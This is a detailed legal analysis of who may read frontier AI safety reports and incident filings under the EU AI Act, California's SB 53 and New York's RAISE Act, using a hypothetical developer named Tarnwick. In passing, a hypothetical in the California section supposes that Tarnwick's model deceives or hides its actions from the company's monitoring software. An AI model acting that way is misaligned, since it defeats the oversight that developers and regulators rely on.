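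A provider may object to an expert, giving reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard is high, presumably to stop a provider from delaying an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another. The Commission may also end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to keep information secure.

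These rules have no cooling-off period. An expert who finishes evaluating Tarnwick's model in June could start work for a rival in July. The expert still couldn't reveal what they had learned, but it would be hard to tell whether they were using it.

### Lawyers for an accused company, and disputed claims of secrecy

A company that the European Commission intends to fine has a right to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. Under the Commission's rules, the company gets access once it has received preliminary findings. The company itself gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts redacted.

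The accused company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see far more. They normally get the documents on the Commission's file without redactions, though not the internal papers of the Commission, the scientific panel or the national authorities. The company must name these advisers to the Commission in advance, and they may not be company employees. They may not share what they read with the company. If an adviser takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it ends, both the adviser and the company must tell the Commission. The adviser must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the documents.

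Suppose the AI Office compared Tarnwick's biology tests with a competitor's and put both reports on the file. Tarnwick's outside experts could probably read the competitor's report in full. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold or redact a document if the likely harm to the company that submitted it outweighs its importance for Tarnwick's defence. It may also at any time give the experts redacted versions of some or all documents to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden.

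The same rules let the Commission challenge exaggerated confidentiality claims. It can set a deadline for a company to justify the claim for each document or part of a document, provide a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the company does not do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

The Commission can also overrule a confidentiality claim, either because the information is not secret or because an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. It must first tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision, and must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

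This procedure covers only information that the Commission obtains for formally opened proceedings that may end in a fine. Tarnwick could mark every page of its Model Report as a trade secret, and these rules would not require it to justify any marking unless the AI Office opened such proceedings.

### Warnings and foreign regulators

Article 78(4) preserves authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. It also preserves duties to provide information under national criminal law. Suppose Tarnwick tells the AI Office that attackers stole part of a model through a flaw in widely used software. Confidentiality would be dangerous if it stopped the Office from warning other developers, who may have the same flaw. Article 78(4) creates no new rights or obligations, so the Office would need a basis elsewhere in the law to warn them.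 The Office could presumably describe the flaw without naming Tarnwick or explaining how the model works.

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with the relevant international and trade agreements, and the other country must have a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission or member state that guarantees adequate protection. The EU AI Act does not require the Commission or member state to ask the developer's permission or notify it.

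Paragraph 5 could matter for California and New York, whose agencies will receive much less documentation on the same models. It refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries", and a US state is not a third country. The AI Office would probably need an arrangement with the United States that extended to state agencies before it could send Tarnwick's Model Report to Cal OES. An intelligence service would have trouble qualifying because it is not a regulator. Tarnwick can send its own report to Californian officials without an arrangement.

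### What happens after a leak

Article 78 sets no penalty for a leak. The large fines in the AI Act apply to companies that break its rules and do not cover an official who leaks a file.

Article 339 of the Treaty fills part of the gap. It forbids officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, including information about companies, even after they leave office. It sets no penalty either, so the practical sanctions come from the EU's Staff Regulations, which prohibit unauthorised disclosure and allow disciplinary measures up to dismissal. The only consequence for an outside expert in the European Commission's procedural rules is the end of the appointment, though the expert's contract may provide for more. Officials of national authorities are subject to national law, which differs between member states.

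A company whose document leaked could claim damages from the EU under Article 340 of the Treaty. It would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, actual loss, and a causal link between the two. The causal link may be the hardest to prove, because AI Office staff, an outside laboratory, a national authority and the company's own employees may all have had copies before the leak.

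Damages also suit only some kinds of harm. Tarnwick can try to calculate its lost sales if a rival uses its leaked training methods. But if someone publishes the prompts that made Tarnwick's model help with a pathogen, most of the danger falls on the public, and compensating Tarnwick does not reduce it. For that material, limiting who gets a copy matters much more than any remedy.

### Insiders who disclose lawfully

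Article 78 protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. Article 5 gives a defence against trade-secret claims to, among others, people exercising freedom of expression and people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest.

The EU AI Act applies this exception to trade secrets and business information but not to the other four interests protected by Article 78. An AI Office official who published a developer's weapons test to expose wrongdoing might fall within the exception and still breach Article 78 by endangering public security. The official would also be subject to the Staff Regulations, which direct whistleblowers to report first to their superiors or to the EU's anti-fraud office.

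Article 78 does not bind Tarnwick's own employees. Their main obstacles are their contracts and trade secret law, and they can avoid many of the risks by reporting to the AI Office instead of publishing. In November 2025, the Office opened an online tool through which people can report anonymously.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, which protects them against retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. This protection began on 2 August 2026, because Article 113 does not list Article 87 among the provisions that started early. People who used the AI Office's whistleblower tool in its first eight months therefore lacked this protection, though another law might have helped if their report also concerned, for example, data protection. The Directive works through the national laws of member states, so it may offer little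 protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

The Commission's procedural rules create a further risk for insiders. People who voluntarily supply their own documents or information "agree" that the Commission may grant access to it under the rules on access to the file. If an engineer wrote an account of how Tarnwick hid a test result, and the Commission later opened proceedings, Tarnwick's outside lawyers might be able to read the full account. They could not show it to Tarnwick, and the Commission could withhold it in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would harm the engineer. The Whistleblower Directive's duty to protect a reporter's identity should also help the engineer. Still, an insider who wants to stay unknown would be wise to leave out identifying details even when reporting in confidence.

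### Whether trade secrecy obstructs the regulators

*Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci's July 2025 article on the Oxford Business Law Blog, argued that Article 78 lets companies use trade secrecy to block the authorities meant to supervise them. According to Gauci, a company need only assert that something is confidential, and the regulator must then litigate to see it.

The text of Article 78 does not support Gauci's reading. He quotes it as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words do not appear there. He also treats "strictly necessary" as the test for disclosing information, but the EU AI Act applies that phrase to what authorities may request. Article 78 restrains the authorities that hold documents and gives companies no right to withhold documents from them. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and access to a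 model under Article 92, and it can fine a company that refuses.

A company could still use the necessity test to challenge a request. Tarnwick might argue, perhaps correctly, that the AI Office can assess its security without a map of every server. Winning that argument would narrow the request but would not give Tarnwick a general power to keep secrets from the regulator.

Gauci also relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets to avoid explaining its method to a person it had scored. The Court held that secrecy could not justify a blanket refusal, and that an authority or court, not the company, must weigh the competing interests. This solution depends on an authority or court that can see the secret and keep it confidential, so the ruling fits Article 78 quite well, although Gauci thinks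 the two contradict each other.

As far as outsiders can tell, the first months of enforcement have not brought the obstruction he predicted. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. ECO reports that by 9 November the companies had answered and the Office was analysing the replies. Virkkunen did complain that the Office lacked an overall picture of recent incidents and had learned of some from the press. One reason she gave was that companies don't always know what their AI agents are doing. She did not mention trade secrets, though a company can heavily redact a reply without the public hearing about it.

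Gauci's stronger criticism was that the Act had no procedure for testing claims of confidentiality. He proposed giving companies 30 days to justify them. A year later the Commission adopted a similar procedure, but it sets the deadlines itself and the procedure covers only cases that may end in a fine. He is still right about the Model Reports and frameworks that companies submit routinely, where a company can label something a trade secret without giving reasons. The AI Office still sees the document, but the label may influence what the Office is later willing to show anyone else. Under the Code of Practice, signatories could be asked to justify their confidentiality claims when they submit a document, while the people who wrote it still remember which passages are sensitive.

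## Who may see reports filed in California and New York

California's and New York's rules on who may read the documents Tarnwick files are much shorter than the EU's. California has additional rules for employees who warn the authorities about their company, while New York relies on general employment law for those employees.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|
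| Who receives reports | Cal OES; the Attorney General, for employee reports | The New York office |
| Staff who may read reports on internal use | Those with "a specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |
| Where incident reports may go next | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
| Where internal-use summaries may go next | The act lists nobody | Other governmental entities |
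| Secrecy and security risks when sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them |
| Protection for employees who report | Special rules for some safety staff | None in the act |
| Penalty for an official who leaks | None in the act | None in the act |

### How the reports arrive

The California portal is on the web pages of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. Developers and members of the public use the same portal, and Cal OES tells both that they can submit reports confidentially. This goes beyond SB 53, which requires a confidential route only for internal-use summaries.

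Cal OES must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. A hospital that believes an out-of-control model injured its patients could file a report and never learn whether anyone read it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

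Some information may never reach Cal OES, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Suppose Tarnwick tests its model with a federal agency under a contract that forbids it to tell anyone the results, and the model deceives Tarnwick's monitoring software during the tests. Tarnwick could argue that it need not report this to California. The exception covers only the conflict itself, so Tarnwick would still have to report whatever the contract allowed. The RAISE Act has no such clause, though federal secrecy law would override it in a real conflict.

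New York is still hiring staff for the office that will read its reports, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first appointment on 21 September. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identifies the new official as Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, and reports that more full-time staff will follow. Staff from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already preparing for the law, with help from the state's technology and homeland security agencies.

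The state has also opened a RAISE Portal, where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department asks in its guidance for internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. An agency can usually change guidance more easily than a regulation. The office has the power to adopt regulations and could use one to define who is "authorized to know" what the summaries contain.

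The registration gets less protection than the safety reports. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contacts. The New York State Senate's text excludes nothing else from that list, so DIGIT could probably publish the names of a company's main owners too.

### Which staff may read reports on internal use

SB 53 requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports related to internal use to personnel with "a specific need to know the information". The RAISE Act requires "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to personnel "authorized to know". New York's legislators presumably chose the different words on purpose, since the two acts are so similar elsewhere.

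In California, a person's access to a summary depends on whether their work requires it. An analyst who is investigating Tarnwick needs to see Tarnwick's summary, but a colleague who handles wildfire alerts does not, however senior. Access in New York depends on permission, so DIGIT could issue a memo authorising its whole staff to read every summary, including staff with no particular reason to open Tarnwick's file. The difference may be small in practice, because a manager at Cal OES also has to decide who needs to know, and neither act provides for anyone outside the agency to check such decisions.

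The wording on precautions also favours California's developers, at least on paper. If a separate server for the summaries would cost $300,000 a year, DIGIT could argue that the expense was unreasonable. Cal OES couldn't rely on cost so easily, although it could argue that a new server was unnecessary because its existing ones were secure enough.

Neither act sets a technical standard for security or requires the agency to record who opens a file. Keeping such a record would take little effort, and investigators could use it as a starting point after a leak.

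These limits cover "any reports related to internal use", which may include more than the periodic summaries. Both states' incident forms include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. The incident that Tarnwick discovers on 1 March 2027 occurs during ordinary internal work, so Tarnwick's report on it arguably gets the same protection as its summary. If the model had hidden its actions from Tarnwick's monitoring while working for a customer, neither act would limit which agency staff could read the report. The details could be just as useful to an attacker, so both agencies would do well to apply the same limits to every incident report.

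### Passing reports to the rest of government

Cal OES may need help to understand an incident, so SB 53 lets it or the state's Attorney General send incident reports, and reports from covered employees, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. For example, a federal cybersecurity specialist might understand a report about a model that attacked a power company much better than an emergency planner would. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section has the same list of recipients.

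It omits internal-use summaries. This creates a problem for enforcement, because companies send the summaries to Cal OES, but only the Attorney General can sue over a misleading one. If Cal OES noticed that Tarnwick's summary contradicted its system card, could it show the summary to the Attorney General?

Legislators left the summaries off the list of documents that officials may pass on, which could mean that officials can't share them. But the need-to-know rule mentions "personnel" without specifying whose, so it could cover a state lawyer who needs to read a summary to investigate whether it is false. This second reading seems better, since the penalty for misleading summaries would otherwise be hard to enforce. It helps the Legislature much less, because a committee may want to understand the risks of internal use but would rarely have a specific need to read one company's summary.

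Even if Cal OES couldn't share the summary, it could presumably tell the Attorney General that something looked wrong, who could then try to get the document from Tarnwick under other investigative powers. That would take longer and warn Tarnwick of the investigation.

New York avoids this difficulty because DIGIT may send both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities". It must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General where appropriate, but it does not have to send them. The Attorney General should have staff to read them, since National Law Review reports that she announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

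The RAISE Act's phrase "other governmental entities" also covers more recipients than California's list. The Act does not define it, but its ordinary meaning includes other states, cities and perhaps foreign regulators. Tarnwick's report on the March incident is due in New York 12 days earlier than in California, so DIGIT could forward its copy to Cal OES and give California up to 12 days' extra warning. SB 53 does not expressly allow Cal OES to send reports to New York, because its list includes no other states.

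DIGIT might also be able to send a report to the EU's AI Office. The RAISE Act would not require a confidentiality agreement first, although Article 78 requires one before the Commission shares information with a regulator outside the EU. Article 78 would protect the report once the AI Office had it.

Both acts name risks for officials to consider when they share reports, and these risks concern the same four interests that justify redactions, including trade secrets and national security. California's officials "shall strongly consider" the risks, while New York's "may consider" them at their discretion. Only California's officials would therefore break the law by sharing a report without considering them.

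Under the California rule, officials may still send the full report after considering the risks. A sensible compromise would be to send different versions to different recipients. A federal team repairing a software flaw needs the technical details, but a legislative committee deciding whether to amend SB 53 could usually work without them. Neither act requires officials to remove such details or makes recipients promise to keep the report secret, though New York does exempt forwarded copies of reports from its public records law.

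New York gives DIGIT some reasons that may favour sharing a report, including the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. California lists only reasons for caution, so officials there may hesitate longer in an emergency, when sharing a report quickly would help most.

### Employee reports in California

A company decides what goes into its own reports, and its employees may know what it left out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", whom it calls "covered employees". A developer may not retaliate against them for certain disclosures or make them sign a contract that forbids those disclosures.

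The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The other is that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers. The employee may tell:

- the Attorney General, including through a whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over the employee;
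- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Neither Cal OES nor journalists are on the list. A safety researcher who used Cal OES's public portal might therefore have less protection than one who called the hotline, even though both had told the state about the same incident. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would still help if the researcher was reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, but it would help less if the danger did not involve a suspected violation.

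An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If Tarnwick dismissed a researcher a week after the researcher called the hotline, it would need strong evidence, such as an earlier written decision to close the researcher's team. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

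Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that director.

This channel may solve some problems faster than the state could, but its reports stay within the company. An employee who wants the Attorney General to know about a problem has to report it separately.

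### Who falls outside the California definition

The main criticism of these rules is that they protect too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

The biologist who tests whether Tarnwick's model can help make a weapon is clearly a covered employee, and the engineer who guards the model's weights probably is too. SB 53's employee rules count theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it causes property loss, whereas a company has to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the broader definition, more security work counts as managing the risk of an incident.

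A programmer on Tarnwick's product team who happens to read a message about a hidden test result probably isn't covered, because managing such risks is not part of the job. A scientist at the outside laboratory that tested the model has an even weaker claim to coverage, because she doesn't work for Tarnwick. Either of them might still have the decisive evidence.

A narrow definition may reduce false alarms, because safety staff are more likely to understand an alarming test result. But the company writes the job descriptions, so it could give a team of five people formal responsibility for catastrophic risk while fifty others do work that bears on it, and then argue that only the five are covered.

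The best answer to the critics is in SB 53 itself, where the California Legislature wrote that the new rules do not limit section 1102.5 and specifically mentioned other employees' right to report violations of the act. The programmer could therefore report that Tarnwick had published a misleading system card, because the act prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

That answer does not cover dangerous conduct that is legal. SB 53 requires Tarnwick to describe how it manages risk and to follow its own framework, but Tarnwick could openly adopt a framework that accepts a high risk. A covered employee who thought the danger specific and substantial could report it and keep the special protection, while the programmer would first have to find a violation of some law. The criticism is therefore strongest for warnings about dangerous but lawful conduct, and those warnings matter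 most under a law that sets few substantive safety standards.

The Attorney General may also forward an employee's report to the same recipients as an incident report. Officials must strongly consider certain risks before doing so, but the risk of exposing the employee is not among them. SB 53 does mention the employee's confidentiality in its rules for the Attorney General's annual public report, so legislators were aware of the danger. An official could remove the employee's name before forwarding the report, and other laws may require it, but this part of SB 53 does not.

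### What employees in New York must rely on

The RAISE Act has no rules for employee reports, but it preserves rights under other laws. The most important of those laws for these employees is section 740 of the Labor Law, New York's general whistleblower statute. Section 740 forbids retaliation against employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

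Section 740 covers employees whatever their job, as well as former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. Tarnwick's programmer could therefore have better protection in Manhattan than in San Francisco when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Section 740 normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, which is a drawback for people who don't trust their managers. There are exceptions, such as when the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence, or when there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety. SB 53 lets a covered employee go straight to the Attorney General without proving an exception.

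An employee in New York can also report a suspected critical safety incident to DIGIT as a member of the public. DIGIT may review the report but doesn't have to, and reporting this way does not itself protect the employee against retaliation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's anonymous internal channel, though a company that operates in both states might offer one to all its staff.

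### Outside auditors and researchers

Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, all signed in 2026, concern outside auditors, who are another group of potential readers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law as similar to California's and New York's but with independent safety compliance audits. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

An auditor checking whether Tarnwick followed its framework would need much more than the published version. Useful evidence would include full test reports, records of who approved the model's release, and perhaps the passages Tarnwick redacted. California and New York do not routinely receive any of these, so a private auditor could know more about Tarnwick than either state's officials.

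The staff access limits in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not bind that auditor, because they apply to reports that the agencies hold. An auditor's duty of secrecy has to come from an audit law, trade secret law or a contract with the company. A contract can protect Tarnwick's secrets, but it can also be so broad that it forbids the auditor to tell officials about a serious danger, and the company that pays for the audit usually has a strong influence on the contract's terms. An audit law can prevent this by requiring auditors to keep the company's secrets from the public while guaranteeing that they may speak to the regulator.

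New York is also setting up the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university. The center will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, more than 80 scientists will contribute, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly.

This limit is serious for risks from internal use, which companies mostly describe in confidential summaries. The RAISE Act might allow DIGIT to relax it. DIGIT could argue that the center, as part of a state university, is a "governmental entity" that may receive the summaries. The researchers who read them would presumably need authorisation. DIGIT could begin with one or two who have no ties to a developer, and ask them only whether a summary omits tests that a competent company would have run. This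 would give DIGIT an expert opinion without giving the whole center access to the file.

### If an official leaks a report

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act punishes an official who leaks a report, because their civil penalties apply only to developers. Tarnwick could be fined up to $1 million under SB 53 for failing to send a summary, but the law sets no penalty for a Cal OES employee who posts one online.

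Other laws may also restrict disclosure by government employees. New York's Public Officers Law forbids state employees to disclose confidential information acquired through their official duties, and those who do so knowingly can be fined, suspended or dismissed. A California employee could face discipline under the ordinary rules for state staff. If either state sends a report to a federal agency, federal law makes it a crime for employees there to disclose trade secrets in it without authority. Federal law might therefore protect Tarnwick's training methods more strongly than SB 53 or the RAISE Act does.

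Officials who have read a company's summaries may later join its competitor, since experts in this field move between research groups, governments and developers. *Trust but Verify*, for example, has one author who now works at Cal OES and another who now works at Anthropic. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a waiting period before such a move, and the European Commission's rules for outside experts have the same gap. The state agencies could reduce this risk by limiting each reviewer to a few companies' files, which California's need-to-know rule already seems to require.

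## Asking for the documents under EU access law

Officials, experts and lawyers see a developer's files through their work, but members of the public have to request them. In the EU, they can use Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in a member state, a right of access to documents held by the Parliament, the Council or the Commission, including the AI Office's files. An American reporter in New York has no such right but can ask a colleague in Dublin to make the request.

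Suppose the Dublin journalist wants the Model Report that Tarnwick sent to the AI Office on 1 April 2027.

### From the request to the first reply

The European Commission (2024) sets out the procedure in an annex to its Rules of Procedure. The journalist can apply through an online portal, by email or by post. She must give her real name and a postal address, but she doesn't have to explain why she wants the document.

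She should name the document precisely. The Commission has to search its files, but it must refuse any request that would require a new document. "Tarnwick's Model Report for the model it released in spring 2027" is a good request, while "a list of models that did badly in biology tests" will fail unless officials have already made such a list. The request covers only documents that exist on the day the Commission registers it, so if she applies on 31 March, she will miss the report by a day.

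A request also covers only documents that the Commission holds. The Commission relied on this rule in a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The journalist therefore can't use a request to get Tarnwick's 120-page biology evaluation report, which stays with the company, or a Model Report that the AI Office has already deleted. The Commission counts a document as "held" if it has registered the document or has created and stored it in its own systems. If Tarnwick only let officials read a document on the company's server, the Commission could argue that it held nothing. Officials could prevent this by registering a copy.

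The Commission has 15 working days to reply, and can take another 15 if the request is complex or large. Unless the answer is obvious, it must consult the document's author during that time and allow at least five working days for a response. Tarnwick is the author of the Model Report. If the file also contains a report by the outside laboratory that tested the model, the laboratory is the author of that report, and the Commission consults Tarnwick about it only if the circumstances justify doing so.

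Tarnwick can object but has no veto. If the Commission decides to release the report anyway, it must tell Tarnwick and wait ten working days after Tarnwick acknowledges the notice, during which Tarnwick can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to block the release.

If an exception covers only some passages, the Commission has to release the rest. It can't release them only to the person who asked, because a document disclosed under the regulation becomes available to everyone, normally on the Commission's website. The Commission therefore can't use this law to share the results of a weapons test with a trusted biologist in confidence. Officials have to judge each passage on the assumption that anyone could read it, including people who would use it to cause harm.

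### Challenging a refusal

The journalist has 15 working days to challenge a refusal through a "confirmatory application". The Commission's Secretary-General reviews the decision afresh and needs the Legal Service's agreement. The journalist can drop documents from her request at this stage but can't add any. The Commission again has 15 working days to answer, which it can extend by another 15. If it doesn't answer in time, she can treat the silence as a refusal. If everyone takes the maximum time, the two rounds last 75 working days, or about three and a half months.

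The journalist can then go to the General Court or the Ombudsman. The court can annul the refusal, but the Commission would usually then make a new decision and might refuse again on better grounds. She needs a lawyer to sue, has about two months to do so, and may have to pay the Commission's costs if she loses. The Ombudsman is free and can inspect the document, but cannot force the Commission to release it. A complaint to the Ombudsman doesn't extend the deadline for going to court, so she has to choose quickly.

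The applicant may also apply again if the facts or the law have changed in a way that might justify wider access. The end of an investigation would be a good reason to reapply.

### The exceptions the AI Office is most likely to use

Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001 lists the reasons for refusing access. Four of them are particularly relevant to the AI Office's files.

| Exception | What it might cover in the file on Tarnwick's model | Can an overriding public interest defeat it? |
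|---|---|---|
| Public security | Prompts that made the model help with a pathogen; how Tarnwick guards the weights | No |
| Commercial interests | Training methods; plans for future models | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | The AI Office's questions about a suspicious test result | Yes |
| Unfinished decisions | A draft opinion on whether the safeguards are adequate | Yes |

The public security exception gives the most protection. If release would undermine public security, the Commission must refuse, even if the public would benefit greatly from reading the document. The European Ombudsman has noted that institutions have wide discretion over the group of interests that includes public security, and the courts mostly check for clear errors. This rule is sensible for pathogen instructions, but officials could be tempted to use it to withhold a whole report. It is safer to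 remove the instructions and release the conclusion that the model could provide them, if that conclusion doesn't help an attacker.

The commercial interests exception will probably cause more arguments. Tarnwick may lose customers over a poor test result, and it may call that a commercial harm even if the result reveals nothing a competitor could copy. The courts have held that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.

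The exception for unfinished decisions applies only if the Commission still has a decision to make and can show that release would *seriously* undermine its decision-making. If officials have read Tarnwick's report, found no problem and plan no further action, there is probably no pending decision that giving the report to the journalist could disrupt. A related exception can protect officials' internal opinions even after a decision, but it doesn't cover a report written by the company.

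### Whether Article 78 adds another ground for refusal

Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't mention Regulation 1049/2001. This leaves room for disagreement about what officials should do when the access regulation would require them to release something that Article 78 protects.

The Commission could argue that Article 78 is a separate ground for refusal because it is newer than the access regulation and deals specifically with AI. It could add that legislators could have required companies to publish their full safety reports if they had wanted the public to read them. The Commission's procedural rules for AI Act fines also support this argument. Under those rules, the Commission may not disclose business secrets that it obtained for such a case unless the AI Act or the rules on access to the file provide otherwise, and the access regulation is not among these exceptions.

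A journalist could reply that Article 78 restates existing confidentiality duties, which the access regulation (Regulation 1049/2001) already limits. The EU AI Act requires authorities to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and the access regulation is Union law. The interests that Article 78 protects also largely match the regulation's exceptions. Commission staff's general duty of confidentiality similarly applies "without prejudice to" the regulation. The Commission's procedural rules on fines can't take away a right that Parliament and the Council granted in a higher-ranking law.

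The journalist has the better argument. Article 78 requires only that officials act in accordance with Union law, and an official who releases a document because the access regulation requires it is doing so.

Whether Article 78 is a separate ground for refusal matters most for trade secrets. Suppose the Model Report shows that Tarnwick's safeguards fail against a common kind of attack, and Tarnwick claims the passage as a trade secret. If Article 78 were a separate ground, the AI Office could refuse access simply because it accepted the claim. Under the access regulation, it must also consider whether the public's interest in knowing about the weakness outweighs Tarnwick's interest in keeping it secret. The AI Office would refuse to release the pathogen instructions either way.

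### When the Commission may refuse without examining the document

The Commission normally has to examine each document and explain how its release would cause harm before refusing access. For certain files, the EU courts let it presume that release would be harmful, which is known as a general presumption of confidentiality. The applicant then has to show that the presumption doesn't apply to the document or that an overriding public interest justifies release. Either is difficult to show without having read the document.

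The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* lists files to which the courts have applied the presumption, including those on mergers, state aid and ongoing fraud investigations. In each area, the law requires the Commission to keep the file confidential and gives outsiders no right to see it. The courts reasoned that these limits would have little effect if anyone could get the file through an access request.

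In December 2024, the Commission added a list of presumptively confidential documents to its Rules of Procedure. The list covers files under the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and "comparable administrative procedures". *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, an analysis by the campaign group Privacy International, notes that no court had recognised a presumption for either act when the Commission adopted the list. It also quotes internal guidance in which the Commission admits refusing access to whole categories of documents for which the courts have "not (yet)" established a presumption. The Commission would therefore probably try to treat AI Act files as presumptively confidential too.

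The list may not survive two legal challenges to the new rules. Both were before the General Court in November 2025, one brought by Emilio De Capitani and others and the other by the environmental group ClientEarth. Even if they fail, the Commission's internal rules can't change what Regulation 1049/2001 requires.

In AI Act cases that may end in a fine, the Commission has a strong argument for a presumption against disclosure. Only the accused company and its advisers get access to the file, and they may use the documents only for that case and related ones. These rules closely resemble those for cartel cases, where the courts have accepted such a presumption.

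The argument is much weaker for a Model Report that a company submits routinely, because there is no investigation to protect. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report that a company had submitted to get a drug approved. The Court held that the agency didn't have to presume the report confidential and that the company had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. A Model Report is comparable because it is also a company's evidence about the safety of its own product. However, the medicines agency wanted to release the report, so the ruling is less useful against an authority that prefers secrecy.

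### The dispute over X's risk report

The real case closest to the journalist's request concerns the social media platform X. Under the DSA, X must assess risks such as illegal content and send the Commission a report. A journalist asked for the first report on 26 September 2023, 12 days after the Commission received it.

The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. It opened an investigation into X in December, and in June 2024 it refused again, this time also citing the investigation. The same could happen to the Dublin journalist, whose request might be easier to refuse at the second stage than at the first.

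X published a redacted version in November 2024, on the last day the law allowed. The journalist thought it hid key parts, so he continued his complaint to the Ombudsman. She found that the Commission should have examined the report itself instead of relying on a presumption, and recommended the widest possible access, including to passages X had redacted. The Commission didn't accept this. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration. After more than two and a half years, the journalist still didn't have the unredacted report.

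The Ombudsman's main reason was that the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk reports, so a platform can't expect the whole report to stay secret. That reason doesn't apply to AI models, because the AI Act doesn't require Tarnwick to publish its Model Report. The Commission could fairly say that the company expected confidentiality.

Her answer to another of the Commission's arguments might still help people requesting AI documents. The Commission warned that release would damage the trust its dialogue with platforms depends on. She replied that platforms must cooperate by law and can be fined if they don't. AI developers also have to answer formal requests, but the Code of Practice is voluntary, and some might leave it if the AI Office released too much of their Model Reports.

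The Commission also called the journalist's wish to scrutinise X's compliance a private interest. The Ombudsman rightly disagreed, because the risks affect society at large. The Commission's position would be even harder to defend if someone requested documents about a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

### How hard it is to show an overriding public interest

Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, tried to use the public interest test to learn about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project. One of its aims was to develop software that could detect lies from travellers' facial expressions. He sent his request to the European Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt.

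Breyer asked for documents about the project's authorisation and documents its participants had written during the project. The agency released parts of some documents and refused others, mainly to protect the participants' commercial interests. In *Breyer v REA* (T-158/19), the General Court ruled partly in his favour in December 2021. It found that the agency had failed to decide on his request for the authorisation documents and had withheld information that the commercial interests exception didn't cover, such as general discussion of whether such technology is ethical and legal. But it allowed the agency to withhold details of the participants' own tools and methods. Breyer appealed for wider access, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 (C-135/22 P).

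Because the ruling distinguishes between a technology and a discussion of its risks, the Dublin journalist has a better chance of getting Tarnwick's general account of a danger than its method for reducing that danger. She could also argue that the public has a greater interest in a model that millions of people already use than in a research project. The Commission might answer that Tarnwick's published system card already meets that interest, since the General Court gave weight to the iBorderCtrl participants' duty to publish their results.

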